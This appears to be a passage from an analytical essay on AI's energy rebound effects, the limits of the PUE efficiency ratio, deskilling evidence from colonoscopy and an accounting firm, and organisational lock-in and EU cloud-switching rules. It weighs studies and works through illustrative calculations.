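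The best public comparison of efficiency and electricity use comes from Google. *Plateau That Never Comes* (Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) cites the company's report that its data centres deliver over six times as much computing power per unit of electricity as they did five years earlier. Yet their total electricity use grew by 27% in 2024. A sixfold gain over five years averages about 43% a year. If efficiency improved at that rate in 2024, computing must have grown by about 82%. Electricity use would have stayed level only if computing had grown by about 43%.

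Other measures also suggest that AI use is growing. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year. IMD's *AI keeps getting cheaper your bill keeps going up* (2026) describes how Uber used up its AI budget for 2026 in four months after a coding tool spread among its 5,000 engineers. Energy demand does not rise exactly in step with AI use, capacity or spending, but according to the IEA, electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by half in 2025.

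Not all of this growth is rebound, because models also became more useful and people might have used them more even at the old price. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 523 studies of AI's environmental effects and found that only 11% considered wider consequences such as rebound. Researchers therefore cannot yet say how much of the growth comes from efficiency.

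A data centre costs far more to build than to run, so its owner has a strong reason to use any saving in computation for more work. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical 1-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Once the centre is built, leaving chips idle saves very little. If engineers halve the computation per task, the owner can cut the price and sell twice as many tasks on the same chips. The energy per task then falls by half, but the data centre's electricity bill hardly changes.

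Gujral and colleagues conclude that companies should have to show that their total use of energy, water and materials is falling before they call their growth sustainable. That is a reasonable test, but efficiency gains still have value when a company fails it. Without its gains since 2019, Google would have needed over six times as much electricity to do the same amount of computing, although it would probably have done much less.

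### How a ratio can improve while consumption grows

The most common measure of a data centre's efficiency says nothing about how much electricity it uses in total. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is

total power used by the facility / power used by its computing equipment.

A PUE of 1 would mean that no power went to cooling, lighting or wiring losses. *The fallacy of sustainable Generative AI* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2026) cites a report for the European Commission that puts the European average at about 1.36, and at 1.21 for data centres larger than 10 megawatts.

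Suppose a data centre at the European average either expands and installs better cooling, or stays the same size and installs more efficient computers:

| | Computing | Cooling and other overhead | Total | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data centre | 100 MW | 36 MW | 136 MW | 1.36 |
| Three times the computing, with better cooling | 300 MW | 63 MW | 363 MW | 1.21 |
| More efficient computers, same cooling | 80 MW | 36 MW | 116 MW | 1.45 |

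The expansion improves the ratio even though total consumption rises by 167%, while the efficient computers worsen it even though consumption falls by 15%. In practice, the efficient computers would also need less cooling, but the ratio would still worsen unless the overhead fell by at least the same percentage as the computers' power use.

PUE is still useful for finding wasteful cooling. Improving it from 1.36 to 1.21 cuts the electricity needed for a given computing load by 11%. But large companies have already made most of this saving. Gujral and colleagues put these companies' data centres at about 1.1 to 1.2. At 1.1, even perfect cooling and wiring would save only another 9%. Before the AI boom, several influential studies projected that better cooling and fuller use of servers would keep data centres' electricity use roughly flat as computing grew, but cooling can now contribute little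 more.

Onitiu and colleagues also argue that the ratio encourages operators to build larger facilities, because they need ever more investment in cooling to keep improving their scores. They offer an illustration but no data, and demand for computing gives operators a far stronger reason to expand. Their proposals, which do not depend on this claim, would have operators report efficiency against a fixed baseline and show how later growth affects the savings. Just publishing total electricity use beside the ratio would make the first two rows of the table easy to tell apart.

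### When owners replace their chips

Where a site has a fixed supply of power, its owner may replace chips that still work. If new chips do three times as much computing per watt, the site can sell three times as much computing without a larger grid connection. Energy per task falls by two-thirds, the site's total energy use stays the same, and the old chips become second-hand equipment or electronic waste. Gujral and colleagues want companies to justify each purchase against repairing or reusing what they have. Longer use would reduce waste and the pollution from making chips, but it would also keep less efficient chips running.

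Frequent replacement also makes it easier to leave a supplier. A data centre's owner can choose a new one about every five years, whereas a coal plant's owner faces a similar choice perhaps once in 40 years. Once the old chips are due for replacement, software is the main remaining obstacle to switching.

Chip makers could make machine learning less dependent on matrix multiplication by giving up a little speed for flexibility. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg recommend adding more general functions to the chips that already dominate, as Nvidia once did with its graphics chips. Researchers could then test an unfamiliar method on hardware that data centres would buy anyway, without first raising the money for a new chip.

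## Organisations that rely on machine learning

A data centre's owner can change chip supplier every few years, but a hospital or government office that runs on machine learning may find it harder to stop. Robbins and van Wynsberghe (2022), in *Our New Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, argued that society should therefore find out what AI costs the environment before coming to depend on it. By AI they mean machine learning. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

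1. AI is becoming infrastructure, like the electricity grid.
2. Infrastructure is hard to change once people depend on it.
3. Nobody knows AI's full environmental cost.
4. People should therefore establish that cost before they become dependent.

The claim that AI is infrastructure relies on a list of infrastructure's properties from the sociologist Susan Leigh Star. Infrastructure sits inside other technologies, and people hardly notice it until it fails. It must also build on older systems, as the internet first ran over telephone lines. AI fits this description fairly well. A Netflix viewer sees the recommendations but not the program that chose them. When Facebook, which uses AI to select what people see, went down in 2021, many businesses in Ghana could not operate.

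The Ghanaian businesses are weak evidence about AI. They had lost their means of displaying goods and keeping in contact with customers, and the loss would have been just as serious if Facebook had shown the newest posts first instead of using AI to rank them. Technologies can also have Star's properties to different degrees. A spelling checker is built into other programs and goes unnoticed, but an office could easily switch it off.

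The argument therefore depends mostly on whether AI is hard to change. On this point, Robbins and van Wynsberghe rely on a comparison with coal plants, which are expensive to build and cheap to run. The comparison suits data centres and their power plants better than the organisations that use the data centres. A hospital usually rents its AI and has spent little on equipment for it, so anything that ties it to AI must come from its staff, records and procedures.

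Their claim about unknown environmental effects is better supported. Estimates often leave out making and scrapping chips and sensors, transmitting data, and retraining models when people's behaviour changes, as it did in the Covid-19 pandemic. Research has grown since 2022, but unevenly. Of the environmental studies that Luna Carmeno and colleagues reviewed, 72% dealt with energy or carbon dioxide and fewer than 5% with water. Şimşek adds in *Information is Physical* that the makers of most recent leading commercial models have not disclosed how much energy the models use.

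### Material, cognitive and institutional ties

Schön and colleagues explain more fully what could make AI hard to abandon. Material lock-in comes from expensive, long-lived data centres and supply chains. Cognitive and institutional lock-in, which they treat together, arises when one way of building AI becomes the normal one. Universities teach it, standards are based on it, and researchers and officials begin to overlook methods that need less computing. They also describe a "governance lock-in", in which rules cover only AI's direct energy use and so give nobody a reason to develop a different kind of system.

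This is a framework rather than a set of findings. It is based on a literature review, for which one author selected the sources, and six interviews, two for each of three industries. Most of it concerns the people who build AI rather than those who use it.

One of the two specialists interviewed about waste sorting found that a model trained at one plant failed at another nearby. The other worked for a company that had given up trying to build a single model for all kinds of waste. A plant that changes supplier may therefore have to wait while the new system is trained on its particular waste, even if the new system is better in general.

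### Collingridge's dilemma

The advice to establish the cost first is hard to follow, for a reason David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. CFCs fit this pattern, since whole industries used them before anybody warned that they could damage the ozone layer.

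Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people could correct later at a reasonable cost. He thought predictions of a technology's effects were usually poor, so he did not advise waiting until people could make them. Robbins and van Wynsberghe's advice differs because it requires people to know the effects in advance.

The dilemma applies to only some of AI's effects. A developer can measure the electricity that a model uses as soon as it goes into service, so when that figure is unknown, it is mostly because developers keep it secret. Nobody can measure in advance how many people will use the model, what they will stop doing for themselves, or whether they could start doing those things again. Evidence on those questions has to come from organisations that already use AI.

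### Doctors working without their AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The system then switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

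The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The examinations involved 1,443 patients and 19 doctors, who had 28 years' experience on average. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% afterwards when they worked without it. That is 60 fewer patients in every 1,000, with a margin of error from 16 to 105.

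The study was observational and had no comparison group, because every centre got the system. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382, and that tired or hurried doctors might miss more. He also doubted that people with decades of practice could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they had changed their habits instead. The patients also differed, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

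Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a milder interpretation in a published letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may give more attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They called this "skill reallocation" and considered it harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it would need without AI. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

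A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so their percentages can't be compared directly with the Polish ones.

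| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI clearly helped the less experienced Norwegians while they were using it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies disagree because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The decline may therefore be a temporary change in attention that fades when the AI is removed. But three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and more than a year of added practice could have hidden a loss in that group.

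If the decline is temporary, it is a switching cost and not lock-in. A hospital that gave up AI might go through some bad months and then recover. But all the doctors in both studies had learned to work without AI. Even the less experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved doctors' later work, but it assessed only six people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

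### An accounting firm that forgot how

A firm in northern Europe lost the skill to carry out one of its procedures. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) calls the firm AccComp to protect its identity. AccComp has nearly 1,000 employees and keeps accounts for other companies. Part of the work is to record how fast a client's buildings and machines lose value. The country's accounting rules treat this differently from its tax rules, official guidance is sparse, and a mismatch that builds up over several years is hard to trace. Accountants learn the task mainly by doing it.

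AccComp bought a program that did calculations for its accountants. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that over the next seven years the accountants lost track of what the program was doing, stopped practising the task and checked the results less carefully. Neither they nor their managers necessarily noticed, because the work was still getting done. The firm then withdrew the program to simplify its computer systems. Experienced accountants, including one who had been there for 15 years, found that they could no longer do the job. According to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, this caused major problems for clients.

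The researchers explain the loss as a vicious circle. A quick solution removes the immediate problem, so people neglect the slower one, which makes the quick one more necessary. This resembles increasing returns to adoption, except that it happens inside a single organisation and needs no other users. Each year of using the program made it harder to work without it.

AccComp recovered because its accountants relearned the task by doing it. This was laborious, but possible because people who had once known the task still worked there. The case is also limited as evidence about AI because it concerns one firm, relies on people's memories, and does not describe the program as machine learning. But it shows that an organisation may not discover that it depends on software until after cancelling it.

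### When the old procedure is out of reach

A hypothetical benefits office shows how the same process could go further. The office receives 3,000 claims a week. Each caseworker can decide 50, so the office employs 60. It tries a program that drafts decisions, while the caseworkers still decide every claim. At this stage, the office can stop using the program at no cost beyond the fee.

The trial goes well, and within two years 20 caseworkers are checking the program's drafts. The other 40 posts have gone, which saves €2 million a year at €50,000 per post. The office then redesigns its application form to suit the program. When the benefit rules change, the supplier updates the program but nobody updates the staff handbook. After six years, most of the caseworkers have never decided a claim from the beginning.

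If the supplier now withdraws the program, the 20 caseworkers can decide at most 1,000 claims a week, even at the old speed. The backlog grows by 2,000 a week. If it takes six months to hire and train 40 more people, 52,000 claims will be waiting when they start. The full team of 60 can then only keep up with new claims, so the backlog never shrinks. Claimants who need the money for rent cannot wait, so the office buys another program.

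This office is locked in to automation, though not to one supplier, if the test is what an owner buys when the old machine fails. The supplier may still have some power over the office. If the program costs €500,000 a year, the price could rise fourfold before it cancelled out the saving in wages, and the office might pay even more to avoid a backlog. How much the supplier can charge depends on how easily the office can switch to a rival.

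### Changing supplier

*EU Data Act* (Langer, 2026) names three things that tie customers to a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing over the internet: contracts, data formats and the connections through which programs exchange information. An organisation that uses machine learning may also be tied to its supplier because its staff have corrected thousands of the system's mistakes, chosen when it should refer a case to a person, and learned which of its answers to distrust. A new supplier can import the records of this work, but not necessarily what the old system learned from them.

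The Data Act, an EU law that has applied since September 2025, addresses some of these ties. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that customers can leave with at most two months' notice and that the move should normally take at most another 30 days. The rules cover rented software as well as rented computers. From 12 January 2027 most providers may no longer charge for switching, including for transferring data out, though they may still impose proportionate penalties for ending a contract early.

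Transfer fees are probably a small part of the cost of switching providers. Suppose a hospital has 50 terabytes of records and its provider charges 8 cents a gigabyte to move them. The transfer would cost €4,000, while paying ten specialists €8,000 a month each to spend three months connecting and testing the new system would cost €240,000. Some large providers had already cut their fees by the time the law applied. TechRound reports that Google had dropped some transfer charges, and that most Amazon customers paid nothing because their first 100 gigabytes each month were free.

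The rules on contracts and technical barriers could matter more, but their meaning is unsettled. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's analysis, *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, it is unclear whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or only have its data moved. It is also unclear how much a provider must do to help the customer's system work equally well elsewhere.

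The European Commission has also proposed exemptions, and its *Digital Package* lists smaller providers and custom-made services among those that would benefit. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal* explains that the exemption for custom-made services would apply to contracts signed before 12 September 2025 and not cover basic rented computing. Customers with custom-made services may well need help most, since a system built around one organisation's procedures is usually the hardest to replace. In June 2026 the amendments were still under negotiation, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026).

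Even a perfect switching law would leave the benefits office dependent on automation, because it would not bring back the 40 caseworkers. The office could switch programs more cheaply, and the resulting competition might keep the price down.

### Dependence on a service and on its emissions

Organisations can often change models quickly. An office that uses a general language model to summarise letters may be able to replace it in an afternoon, then check the results for a few weeks. Replacement is harder for a sorting plant with a model trained on its own waste. Quick changes let customers move to a model that uses less energy. They are good evidence that a customer is not locked in to a particular model, but much weaker evidence that the customer could do without any model.

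Models can also run on cleaner power. Şimşek compares two language models of similar size, BLOOM and GPT-3. Training BLOOM, released in 2022, used about 433 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitted about 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Training GPT-3 emitted 502 tonnes, and Şimşek attributes the difference mainly to BLOOM's cleaner electricity. BLOOM's training would have emitted about 160 tonnes on power from an efficient gas plant.

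A sixfold difference in emissions is worth having, so Robbins and van Wynsberghe are too quick to call the appeal to renewable power "frivolous". They argue that using so much energy matters in a climate emergency whatever its source. They have a point where clean power is scarce, because a data centre that buys it may leave other customers with coal or gas. Clean electricity also doesn't reduce the emissions from making the equipment. Counting those raises BLOOM's total to more than 50 tonnes, over half of which would remain even if the electricity had been entirely clean.

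A more basic objection is that an organisation can depend on a service without depending on the emissions it causes. The benefits office handles 156,000 claims a year. Suppose its program sends 100 requests to a language model for each claim, and each request uses 2.9 watt-hours, an estimate for ChatGPT that the IEA published in 2024. These requests would use 45 megawatt-hours a year. Generating that electricity in an efficient gas plant would cause 17 tonnes of emissions, about as much as four American petrol cars. The office is thoroughly locked in, but its emissions are small and could fall to almost nothing without changing how it works.

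The objection shows that an organisation can rely on AI without being locked in to carbon, but dependence can still affect emissions indirectly. If a carbon price made AI more expensive, an office with a working alternative might use less of it, while a dependent office would have to pay. Hospitals and benefits offices could also become valuable allies for data centres. If a government wanted to limit a data centre's power supply, the owner could truthfully reply that patients and claimants rely on it. Coal plants gained defenders in a similar way, though there is little evidence yet that this has happened with AI.

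### What each proposal would change

Assessment before deployment is meant to stop people from making early choices in ignorance. Schön and colleagues propose an assessment that includes testing whether a system's social benefits justify its environmental harm. But an assessment matters only if somebody can act on a bad result. One of their interviewees said that some recycling companies buy a sorting system whenever it will pay for itself within about two years.

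An assessment can also be too narrow if it covers only emissions. The benefits office would rightly approve its program on those grounds but overlook the growing difficulty of doing without it. Before signing, the office could estimate how many trained people it would need to do without the program and how long claimants would have to wait. Collingridge's argument is a reason to repeat the estimate at each renewal, when the office knows more and can still leave.

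Reporting duties also address ignorance, but cost less. In AlgorithmWatch's *Stuck in an Unsustainable Infrastructure* (2022), van Wynsberghe called for compulsory measurement as a first step because, without data, any limit on training would be an uneducated guess. She criticised the EU's draft AI Act for not requiring developers to assess ecological harm as a risk. Schön and colleagues report that negotiators later weakened the environmental rules that the European Parliament had proposed. Published figures would let buyers choose the model that uses less energy for the same work. They would not make anyone less dependent, so they are most useful to customers who can still switch.

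Exit clauses reduce switching costs, and a customer can negotiate them most easily before it depends on the supplier. A good clause would require the supplier to hand over the staff's corrections as well as the original records, and to give at least as much notice as the customer needs to replace the service. If the benefits office had six months' warning and the money for salaries, it could train its 40 new caseworkers before the program stopped and avoid the backlog of 52,000 claims.

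Keeping a manual alternative is the only one of these proposals that directly protects skills. Suppose the benefits office decides a tenth of its claims by hand. Those 300 claims a week need six caseworkers instead of two, and the four extra posts cost €200,000 a year, a tenth of what the program saves in wages. The six caseworkers would keep the handbook up to date and could teach others, though they would be too few to replace the program immediately.

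Hospitals could do something similar. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. It is unclear how much practice is enough. In the Polish study, doctors still did nearly half of the examinations without AI after it was introduced, but their detection rate in those examinations fell anyway. If AI caused that fall, a monthly session is unlikely to prevent it. Less experienced doctors may also miss some polyps whenever AI is off, if it helps them as much as it did in Norway. Simulated examinations would avoid that risk, and hospitals could use recordings with known polyps to check whether their doctors were getting worse.
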